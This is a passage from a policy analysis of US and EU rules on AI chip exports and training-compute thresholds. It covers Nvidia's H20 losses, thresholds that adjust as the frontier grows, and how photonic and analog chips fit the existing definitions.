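BIS could amend the entry by interim final rule. The company would then need a licence for its 501st chip, though BIS could not punish it for the first 500 sales. If the company argued in court that the threshold was foolish, it would have almost no chance of winning, because Congress told officials to maintain the list and did not tell them what to put on it. Amending the entry would take time, and the company could keep selling while BIS's engineers produced a workable metric.

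BIS could instead announce that "digital processing unit" has always included this chip, because the chip converts its results to digital numbers before sending them out. That might take a few weeks. If someone challenged the announcement in court, a judge would apply the *Kisor* conditions. The phrase is arguably ambiguous, and the question is technical enough for BIS's expertise to count. For future sales, then, the announcement might work as well as an amendment.

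It would fare much worse in court over the 2027 sales. ECRA allows a civil penalty of up to twice a transaction's value, so BIS could seek $20 million. In a similar dispute, *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), an appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's technical reading of a toxic waste regulation but cancelled General Electric's fine because the company could not have worked out that reading in advance. The accelerator company would have the same defence unless BIS had warned it before it sold the chips.

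Now suppose the company sells no accelerators but keeps them all in Texas and lets Chinese customers use them over the internet. Rewriting entry 3A090 would not help BIS, because a listed chip needs a licence only when somebody exports or transfers it. BIS would have to reinterpret the statute so that a chip counts as exported when a foreigner abroad uses it. The 2009 opinion would count against that reading, as would BIS's own rule of November 2026, which is limited to data centres abroad. If the company sued, it would still face the strict test for claims that an agency exceeded its powers, and it might not find a specific prohibition that BIS had violated. It would have a better chance if it waited for BIS to seek a penalty and contested the meaning of "export" in its defence.

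BIS would also risk more in a dispute over "export" than in one over "digital processing unit", because only Congress could change the result if the Supreme Court rejected its reading of "export", and the ruling would apply to every later kind of chip. If a judge rejects its reading of "digital processing unit", BIS can publish a better definition in the Federal Register.

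## The cost of frequent revision and ways to make it predictable

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can publish a new definition at little expense, but a chip maker may already have billions of dollars' worth of products built to the old one. If BIS waits, though, Chinese buyers keep receiving the chips that officials have decided to restrict. Nvidia's sales of the H20, the chip it designed for China to fit under the 2023 limits, give rough figures for both problems.

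### What a month of delay is worth

Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that began in late January 2025, all made before the government told it on 9 April that the chip needed a licence. That is about $1.9 billion a month, though the usual pace may have been lower because buyers who expected a ban had reason to order early.

It is harder to establish what Chinese developers gained. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party calls the H20 instrumental in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*. In a January 2026 letter reported by MeriTalk, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said that Nvidia's engineering support had helped DeepSeek get frontier results from the H800. Nvidia could sell that chip to China without a licence for about eight months. The committee campaigns for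 tighter controls. Its claim about the H800 is better supported than its claim about the H20, because DeepSeek named the H800 in its account of training V3, the model underlying R1.

More frequent revision might also have stopped some of these chips from being made. Nvidia might not have made the A800 if it had expected to sell it for three months instead of a year. But the same uncertainty would discourage a company from making a weaker chip that BIS is willing to let it export.

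### What the H20 letter cost Nvidia

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, for H20 stock and for parts it had committed to buy. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, the company complained that it had no grace period to sell the stock and said the chip had no market outside China, though it later sold some to a customer elsewhere. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Data Center Revenue Surges to $39.1B Despite China Export Hit* reports that Nvidia also expected to lose $8 billion of revenue the following quarter.

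These figures include both the cost of changing a rule and the cost of having a strict one. One way to separate them is to ask which losses Nvidia would still have suffered if BIS had controlled the H20 from the start.

| Loss | Amount | If BIS had controlled the H20 from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion | Nvidia would have avoided it by not building the chips |
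| Sales lost from 9 to 27 April 2025 | $2.5 billion | Nvidia would have lost them anyway |
| Sales Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter | $8 billion | Nvidia would have lost them anyway |

The write-off and the lost sales overlap, because some of the unsold stock would have supplied those sales. Only the write-off is a cost of revising the rule. Nvidia had also sold the H20 for over a year before BIS tightened the rule. A stricter rule in 2023 would have prevented these earlier sales, so Nvidia probably did better with the late revision than it would have under a strict rule from the start.

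Three months later the government reversed itself on the same chip. According to The Hill, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the change was part of a deal with China over rare earths, and described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. Manufacturers can plan for revisions that follow changes in hardware, but they could hardly have predicted this one that way.

Nvidia could absorb the loss. It reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the same quarter a year later, up 85% (Nvidia, 2026). A smaller company with one product might not survive having the same proportion of its stock in the wrong market.

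### Design cycles, compliance and lost customers

From October 2022 to November 2026, BIS issued seven major chip rules and at least three amendments to them, or about one change every five months. Nvidia introduced the A100 in May 2020, the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 in March 2024, about two years apart. Design work on each generation presumably starts well before the previous one goes on sale, so the rules could change four or more times after a designer chooses a chip's size and memory and before the chip is sold.

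This objection is weaker for chips like the A800 and H20, which Nvidia made by disabling parts of existing designs, than for a chip that a company designs from scratch for a market the rules may close.

Some of the changes had nothing to do with hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) corrected a licence requirement in its January 2025 factory rule 26 days after publishing it. The Semiconductor Industry Association's comments on the October 2023 formula, *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), are dated 17 January 2024, two months after the formula took effect. BIS announced clarifications that April in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024), after companies had spent four and a half months complying with the unclear version.

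Compliance costs also arise both when rules are strict and when they are revised. Under the November 2026 rule, American companies that use an exemption to send chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion must file monthly reports. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must identify the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Companies must keep filing these reports for as long as the rule is in force. When a rule is revised, they must also reclassify products and screen customers again, and some of this work is necessary even when the rule becomes looser.

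Industry comments rarely distinguish the cost of a rule's restrictions from the cost of revising it. In April 2025 the chip makers' association asked BIS to "rethink" the AI Diffusion Rule because its complexity and reach would make American firms less competitive (Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025)). Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025)). Both objected mainly to what the rule restricted, and would presumably have objected just as much if BIS had promised never to change it.

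The argument that customers will turn to foreign suppliers has the same problem. In an August 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while American companies were deploying about 14 million. He also cited a press report that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. Chinese buyers therefore had few good alternatives in 2025. But a buyer who fears the next revision has reason to help Huawei improve, even if Nvidia's chips are better today. That effect might take years to show up in sales. No published study seems to have measured how much investment has moved because the rules kept changing rather than because they were strict.

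Rules that BIS announces and then drops impose costs without any benefit. When BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, it acknowledged that the rule "has never been enforced", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. In autumn 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then about six weeks later suspended the change for a year. The Federal Register notice set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. In both cases, companies that prepared early instead of waiting wasted money, which gives companies a reason to wait next time.

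### Notice periods, existing contracts and review dates

BIS planned to introduce the AI Diffusion Rule slowly. The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025) describes the 120-day comment period as exceptionally long. Hogan Lovells (2025) note that BIS delayed some security requirements for data centres even longer, until January 2026. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the comment period would give the incoming administration time to consult and make changes. The new administration abandoned the rule during that period.

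Advance notice weakens a chip control because buyers can stockpile chips before it takes effect. If BIS had let Nvidia ship H20s until its quarter ended on 27 April, 18 days after the letter, another $2.5 billion worth would have gone to China. Notice weakens a limit on training compute much less, because developers cannot stockpile training runs. They could hurry to finish one before a stricter threshold applied, but they would still need the chips and several months. The three months that the European Parliament and Council have to object to a new threshold therefore also give developers notice, with little loss of safety.

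*Protection for existing contracts* involves the same trade-off. The AI Diffusion Rule had a savings clause that let some shipments proceed after losing their exemption. BIS usually limits these clauses to goods already in transit. Nvidia's charge included purchases for orders received before 9 April. A clause covering signed contracts would have spared it much of that charge, but the chips would have been delivered. Buyers who heard about a draft rule could also sign large contracts before it was published. BIS could discourage this by protecting only contracts signed some months before publication.

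The November 2026 rule gives existing data centres 90 days, but The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that has applied for a licence but not received one when the period ends. BIS could let data centres that applied on time continue until it decides. Without such a provision, how long they remain uncertain depends on how quickly BIS works.

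With a fixed review date, manufacturers would know how long a formula is likely to last and how long they could sell a chip designed to fit under it. An annual review would have been about as fast as BIS has been without a fixed date, since BIS left both the A800 and the H20 on sale for a year or more. BIS could still have used letters for urgent cases. Buyers would probably order more in the months before each review, so BIS would need to keep the outcome secret and apply it at once.

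Another option is a *notification band*, like the one BIS introduced in 2023 for weaker AI chips (Mondaq, 2023). Exporters get an answer within a month, and officials learn who is buying chips near the limit, which helps when they next revise it. However, BIS can object to a shipment, so an exporter cannot promise delivery when it signs a contract. The band's lower edge also became another limit to design around, and Nvidia kept the H20 just below it.

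### Chip limits that adjust themselves

BIS has already used one simple formula. Its January 2026 rule caps a chip's shipments to China at half its American shipments, so if American customers receive 400,000 units, Chinese customers can receive up to 200,000. Nobody has to revise the cap as the market grows. But the formula limits only quantity, and BIS set the speed limits in the same rule as fixed numbers.

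In his August 2025 letter, Moolenaar proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for chip quality too. BIS would allow exports of chips only slightly better than the best ones China could produce at commercial scale. It would compare chips on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth, and update the limits using a yearly intelligence assessment. The proposal would also cap China's total computing power, including its own chips, at 10% of America's.

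The move from Nvidia's H100 to its B200 illustrates Moolenaar's objection to tying the limit to American technology. If exporters could sell China anything up to half as fast as Nvidia's best chip, that move would have raised the limit from a TPP of about 7,900 to about 18,000, which is more than the H100's own TPP, even if nothing had changed in China. Under his proposal, the limit would have risen only if Chinese factories had improved.

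Exporters would find it hard to predict, though, because they could not see the intelligence behind it. The facts are also open to dispute. In *Moolenaar* (2025), a December press release, the committee said Huawei's flagship chip had apparently been made in Taiwan and South Korea, so officials would have to decide whether it counted as Chinese production. The letter also does not define a marginal improvement or explain what to do if a Chinese chip is ahead on speed but behind on memory. The proposal's two parts can also conflict. As China made more and better chips, American companies could sell it better ones, but fewer of them unless America's own total grew quickly enough.

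### A training threshold at one tenth of the largest run

Many proposals for regulating AI models assume that the compute threshold will rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, describes a threshold of 10^26 operations that is meant to rise over time so that it covers only a small number of models. A formula would make the increase automatic. In a study for the European Commission, Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

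Kumar and Manning explain how a regulator might apply such a formula. At the start of each quarter, the regulator would note the largest model to date. Any model trained in the next three months would be covered if it used at least a tenth as much compute as that model.

Suppose the largest known run on 1 January is 5 × 10^26 operations. The threshold for the quarter is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is covered. In March another developer reports a run of 2 × 10^27. The threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 on 1 April, and a new model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is exempt. The EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover both models.

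The formula gives developers more certainty than it might seem. The size of the largest training run to date can only increase, so the threshold never falls unless someone corrects an earlier estimate downward. A developer who is exempt when training starts will normally still be exempt when it ends.

The table compares the formula with two fixed thresholds, using Kumar and Manning's median forecasts. They give cumulative totals for the fixed thresholds, so the yearly figures here are differences between those totals and are approximate.

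| Models newly covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 142 |
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 | 81 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 60 |

Because the formula would cover a steady number of new models each year, a regulator could plan its staffing around that number, or set the threshold at a different fraction of the largest training run to suit the staff it has. A threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 new models a year, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

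The total of 60 assumes that duties still apply to a model after the threshold rises above its compute. If they lapsed instead, the regulator would have far fewer models to supervise at any time, but people might still be using the older ones. The law would have to specify whether the duties lapse, because the formula doesn't cover this.

The number of models can also vary widely around the steady medians. For 2028 the 90% range is 7 to 35 models. In the historical data, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, then fell to 16 and then 11. A regulator staffed for 15 assessments a year would have had too few models to assess in 2020 and too many in 2021.

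### Where the formula breaks down

A secret training run leaves the threshold too low for everyone else. If the largest run is really 2 × 10^27 but the largest known one is 2 × 10^26, the threshold is 2 × 10^25, a tenth of what it should be. Developers far behind the frontier then have duties meant for its leaders, while the secret developer has none. When the run becomes known, the threshold rises tenfold. The leader could also exaggerate the size of its run. It is above the threshold anyway, so reporting a larger figure would do it little harm and could exempt its own smaller models.

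Ansari finds that existing compute rules rely on figures the developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Erben and colleagues suggest calculating each total in two ways. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieved. The other multiplies the model's number of active parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and by six. The results usually agree within a factor of two. That may be good enough for a fixed threshold, where an error affects one model, but under the formula an error in the leader's figure changes the threshold for every developer. Setting the threshold from the trend across several large models, which the study also mentions, would reduce this risk.

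Neither calculation can reveal a run that nobody reports. To find such runs, the study suggests identity checks on cloud customers, a register of large computing clusters and protection for whistleblowers. According to the study, comprehensive checks are probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements.

If the compute used for the largest model stops growing, the formula produces a fixed threshold and other developers catch up with it. Something like this happened in 2024, when the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than the 5 × 10^25 of the year before. They estimate that 31 models that year were within a factor of ten of the largest, about twice their forecast for later years. Conversely, if one company trains a model with twenty times the compute of any earlier one, the previous leader falls below the threshold even though its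 model is no less capable. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute scale or from its closeness to the frontier.

The formula also does not work when the metric has to change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the compute spent on a language model's initial training as an example of a measure that became less useful, because inference scaling and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, now matter more. If the leading developer spends its next budget on longer answers instead of a larger training run, its models improve but the threshold stays the same. Regulators could change what they count, but that would move the threshold too. If they included the compute used to generate training data, and this doubled the leader's total, the threshold would double for everyone even though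 nobody had trained a new model.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds for individual models are flawed even if they adjust over time, and proposes regulating companies instead. A company-level formula could count all the compute a developer uses in a year, for both training and running its models. Shifts between the two would affect the formula less, but officials would still have to agree on what counts as an operation, which is not obvious for every kind of chip.

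## How current rules would treat photonic, analog and in-memory chips

In October 2022 the US export rule on AI chips named analog and photonic processors and gave a formula for their speed. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the rule's entry for AI chips, 3A090, and removed the formula. The entry now covers chips with "digital processing units", and it is unclear whether that includes a chip that multiplies with light or voltages. It is also unclear how training thresholds would apply, because they count a kind of arithmetic that such a chip arguably does not perform.

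### How the chips multiply

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products in each column. An ordinary AI chip does this digitally, using transistors that switch on and off to represent each number as a string of bits.

A *photonic* chip does the multiplication with light. It sets the brightness of a laser beam to represent each input, then passes the beam through optical elements that dim it in proportion to a weight. A detector at the end of each column adds up the light, and a converter turns the total back into bits.

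An *analog* electronic chip uses electricity in the same way. It represents an input as a voltage and a weight as a conductance, so the current through each element is the product of the two. The currents in each column flow into a shared wire, where they add up without any further circuit. The result is slightly noisy because heat and small manufacturing flaws disturb the currents.

An *in-memory* chip multiplies where it stores the weights, so it doesn't have to fetch them. Some in-memory chips are analog and use the memory cells as the conductances. Others are digital and place small logic circuits beside or among the memory cells. For entry 3A090, whether the chip is analog or digital matters more than where it multiplies.

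### From "analog" to "digital" in entry 3A090

The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule covered all three kinds of chip. It included "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units, and its notes listed photonics, memristors (a kind of adjustable resistor) and analog multipliers as examples. Since a voltage has no bit length, the rule multiplied the speed of every analog unit by eight. If a chip had both digital and analog units, the exporter added their scores.

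Suppose an analog chip has a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and processes 400 million lists of inputs a second. Each list takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, so the chip performs 800 trillion operations a second. Its score is 800 × 8 = 6,400, above the threshold of 4,800. Exporting the chip to China would have required a licence if it could also exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.

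The formula itself was flawed. The notes counted 2N − 1 operations for N inputs, which is correct for a column with N inputs and N weights, but they also counted each adjustable weight as an input. Read literally, they give a column with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 weights 3,999 operations instead of 1,999, which roughly doubles the score.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its earlier criteria with total processing performance (TPP). Companies had complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry. BIS considered writing a practitioner's guide with its information-systems advisory committee, but simplified the calculation instead.

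BIS does not appear to have explained why it dropped the analog units. It described the new paragraphs as broader than the old ones, so it probably did not mean to release any chips from control. An exporter could counter that BIS deleted an explicit analog control and put "digital" in its place.

Few accelerators are entirely analog, because they usually need digital circuits for control and for the steps between matrix multiplications. The dispute would therefore be about mixed chips. The entry covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units having" a TPP of 4,800 or more. An exporter could read this as requiring the digital units to reach 4,800 by themselves. BIS could rely on its technical notes, which add up the TPP of every "processing unit on the integrated circuit" without saying that the unit must be digital. On that reading, the analog units would count toward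 the 4,800 if the chip had even one small digital unit.

BIS's reading fits the notes and the purpose of the rule. The exporter's reading fits the grammar, and the 2022 text supports it by showing that BIS knew how to write a provision for mixed chips. BIS could announce its reading without amending the entry, but the announcement would be a weak basis for punishing earlier sales.

| Chip, if fast enough | October 2022 wording | October 2023 wording |
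|---|---|---|
| In-memory, digital arithmetic | Covered | Covered |
| In-memory, analog arithmetic | Covered | Doubtful; a note lists "in-memory processors", but the entry requires digital units |
| Photonic or analog, with digital processing units in the same package | Covered | Doubtful; depends on whether the analog units count towards TPP |
| Photonic or analog, with all digital processing sold separately | Covered | Probably outside |

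A photonic chip at least counts as an integrated circuit, because the list of examples that 3A090 refers to includes optical and multichip circuits.

Later amendments have mainly concerned chip factories. In January 2025, BIS revised the entry's first paragraph and added the note with the factory presumption. *Recent Changes* (2026), from eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists an amendment to the control list on 9 April 2026, the date set for an extension of a factory deadline.

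A chip that falls outside 3A090 may still be controlled under entry 3A991.p, which covers any otherwise unlisted chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations a second, whether or not it is digital. But 3A991.p mostly affects exports to countries that support terrorism, so a company could still sell the chip to most buyers in China without a licence. BIS is also unlikely to be able to restrict the chip through a temporary 0Y521 classification, which it can use only for products that are not already on the list.

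BIS might also apply an older entry for "neural network integrated circuits", which has no speed threshold. The entry seems to describe many analog AI chips fairly well, and Nvidia's chips about as well. BIS probably does not read it as covering Nvidia's chips, since it would then have had little need for 3A090.

### Bit length and area

Even if BIS wins the argument about "digital", exporters still have to calculate a TPP. The calculation uses the bit length of the longest input, but the inputs to an analog multiplication are voltages or beams of light, which have no bit length. The natural substitute is the resolution of the converters that produce them. With 8-bit converters, the example chip has a TPP of 800 × 8 = 6,400. But if noise leaves only five bits of useful precision, its maker could argue for 800 × 5 = 4,000, which is below the main threshold.

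For certain equipment with analog-to-digital converters, BIS already uses the number of bits in the output and expressly excludes the "effective" number that remains after noise. The same approach would work for AI chips, but the notes to 3A090 do not include it.

Some in-memory chips take in an 8-bit number one bit at a time, over eight steps. If each step counts as a separate operation and the weight is 8 bits long, the chip's TPP is eight times that of a chip that does the same multiplication in a single step. An exporter would surely count all eight steps as one operation. That seems right, but the notes do not include this rule.

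The area rule produces stranger results because performance density counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. An optical die normally has none. Suppose a package contains a 600-square-millimetre optical die and a 100-square-millimetre digital die, with a combined TPP of 1,700. Its performance density is 1,700 / 100 = 17, so it needs a licence. If the optical die counted, the density would be 2.4 and the package would be exempt. If no die in the package has non-planar transistors, the area is zero and the density is undefined. BIS presumably wanted to spare chips made with older processes, but it wrote the rule for digital chips, which usually need an advanced process to be fast.

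### A worked example: IBM's NorthPole

NorthPole is a research chip that IBM presented in 2023. It is close to an in-memory chip because it spreads its memory among its computing cores. Its arithmetic is digital. The table uses IBM's published figures.

| Step | Calculation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per cycle | 256 cores × 2,048 = 524,288 | IBM counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations |
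| Operations per second | 524,288 × 400 million = 209.7 trillion | 400 megahertz is the highest speed IBM claims |
| TPP | 209.7 × 8 = 1,678 | The longest input has 8 bits |
| Applicable die area | 800 mm² | The whole die counts, since 12-nanometre processes normally use non-planar transistors |
| Performance density | 1,678 / 800 = 2.1 | – |

NorthPole's TPP is just above 1,600, but its density is too low for either the licence requirement or the notification band. Its TPP is the same whether it is calculated at 8, 4 or 2 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, and four times as many at 2 bits.

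The first assumption matters most. If IBM had counted each paired multiplication and addition as one operation, the TPP would be 3,355 and the density 4.2, and exporters would have to notify BIS before sending a data-centre version to China. IBM's claim of roughly 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second supports the lower figure. A clock about 43% faster would raise the chip's TPP to 2,400, which would also bring it into the notification band.

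The density test favours this design because memory on a logic die counts as area, so a chip that gives much of its surface to memory gets a low density. Yet NorthPole answers questions quickly because its memory is close by. IBM reported in 2024 that 16 of the chips ran a small language model, with three billion parameters, in less than a thousandth of a second per token. The formula leaves out much of what makes the chip useful, as it does with Nvidia's H20.

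Analog and photonic products are further from the thresholds. Mythic advertises up to 25 trillion operations a second for its M1076, an analog in-memory chip. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of 200. The chip's applicable area is zero because Mythic uses a 40-nanometre process with planar transistors. Lightmatter, which makes photonic processors, reported 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second in 2025, or a TPP of 1,048 if the full 16 bits count. Its processor would have to be 4.6 times as fast to reach 4,800. The word "digital" has therefore probably not exempted any important chip yet.

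If analog chips become fast enough, the gap will also affect other rules that use TPP. Licence applicants must state the total TPP of each AI item, calculated from the notes to 3A090, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations. The November 2026 limit on renting out computing power abroad is also based on total TPP. If analog units don't count, a data centre could rent any number of them to Chinese companies and its total TPP would still be zero.

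### Two ways to count a training run

Training thresholds depend on the total number of operations, which a developer can calculate from the hardware or from the model.

The hardware method multiplies chip time by peak speed and by utilisation (the share of that speed achieved). The model method multiplies parameters by training tokens and by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, occur when the model makes its prediction. About four more occur in working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters.

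Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the model method gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

nearly four times the EU threshold. For the hardware method, Meta reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the total is

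(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations,

about 16% higher. The two results are less independent than they look, because Meta's utilisation figure itself compares a count based on the model with the chips' peak speed.

The model method does not depend on the chip, so the result would still be 3.8 × 10^25 operations if Meta had trained the same model on the same tokens with photonic chips. The hardware method requires the chip's peak speed in operations per second, which for an analog chip depends on what counts as an operation. In the earlier example, one pass through the grid replaces two million digital operations. A developer who counted each pass as one operation would report 1.9 × 10^19 for Llama, far below any threshold. Another developer might run every calculation four times and average the results to reduce noise. Counting all four runs would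 give 1.5 × 10^26 for the same model, above California's threshold of 10^26.

The model method can also give a wrong total, because its factor of six assumes the usual training procedure. Some researchers want to train analog hardware without the backward step, since noise makes that step difficult. A procedure that used two forward passes instead would need about four operations per parameter per token, so multiplying by six would overstate the total by about 50%.

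A count based on training tokens is also harder for outsiders to check. A cloud company can see how many chips a developer uses and for how many hours, which are the inputs to the hardware method, but developers often keep the number of training tokens secret. If developers moved to analog chips, regulators would depend more on the count that only the developer can easily make.

### Whether floating-point operations include analog arithmetic

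The European Commission's text of Article 51 refers to the "amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations". One can read "floating point operations" here as a unit, much as engineers rate electric motors in horsepower. Any kind of computation would then count as the number of floating-point operations it replaces.

A developer could reply that the AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one involving floating-point numbers, and that a beam of light is not a floating-point number. This reading could exempt a very large model. An analog chip with fixed weights would still leave some multiplications to digital circuits, mainly in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. By a rough calculation from Llama's published dimensions, attention took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, equal to about 4% of the 3.8 × 10^25 above.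 If only those operations counted, Llama would be well under the threshold of 10^25.

The unit reading is better. It fits the words "measured in", and European courts usually interpret a law by its purpose, which here is to identify models with advanced capabilities. Still, a provider facing a fine could reasonably complain that it couldn't have known this from the definition. The Commission could avoid the argument by designating the model individually. The designation criteria let officials infer training compute from energy use, which would mislead them about analog chips, whose main attraction is low energy use. But the criteria also include the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which are the inputs the model method needs.

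California counts "integer or floating-point operations", and naming two kinds makes it harder to argue that a third is included. But an analog multiplier with converters takes in and returns whole numbers, so one can fairly call what it does an integer operation. California's wording may therefore cover analog training more easily than the EU's definition does. The question is hypothetical for now, because no developer is known to have trained a large model on analog or photonic chips.

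Erben and colleagues suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, with specific exclusions. That wording would cover analog hardware if the law also included a method for converting that hardware's work into operations.

### Closing the gaps

The estimates below are based on how long similar changes have taken. The estimates for 3A090 start from the new chip's first sale unless the table gives a different starting point.

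| Gap | Procedure | Likely time | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" in 3A090 | Interim final rule that restores the 2022 wording | 12 months | A800 |
| "Digital" in 3A090, if analog chips need a new metric | Interim final rule | 29 months | A100 |
| One company's chip | Private letter | 7 to 14 months | H800, A800 and H20 |
| Bit length and die area | Correction to the technical notes | About 5 months after the unclear notes take effect | April 2024 corrections |
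| EU chip controls, if the formula changes | Commitments by member states, then a delegated act | 6 to 22 months from the proposal | 2025 and 2026 lists |
| AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation | New legislation | At least 8 months from the proposal | Digital Omnibus |
| California's count of operations | Recommendation, then a new statute | About 19 months after outside comments close | First review under SB 53 |

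The 12-month estimate is optimistic. BIS knew about the A800 from the start, but the maker of an analog chip that 3A090 does not cover does not have to tell officials about it. The advisory committee that helped BIS write the 2023 formula also no longer appears on the BIS website.

Before any fast analog chip is sold, BIS could restore the 2022 provision for analog units, correct the double counting and adopt its own converter rule for bit length. Few exporters would be affected now, since Mythic's chip has a TPP of 200 and Lightmatter's about 1,000, and the rules would already be in place when the first fast chip arrived. The Commission could fix the count of training compute even more easily. Its 2025 guidelines already let developers estimate the total from either the hardware or the model, and it could add a sentence requiring the model method wherever a chip does not calculate in floating-point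 numbers. Guidelines cannot change the Act's definition, but developers would at least know which number the AI Office expected.
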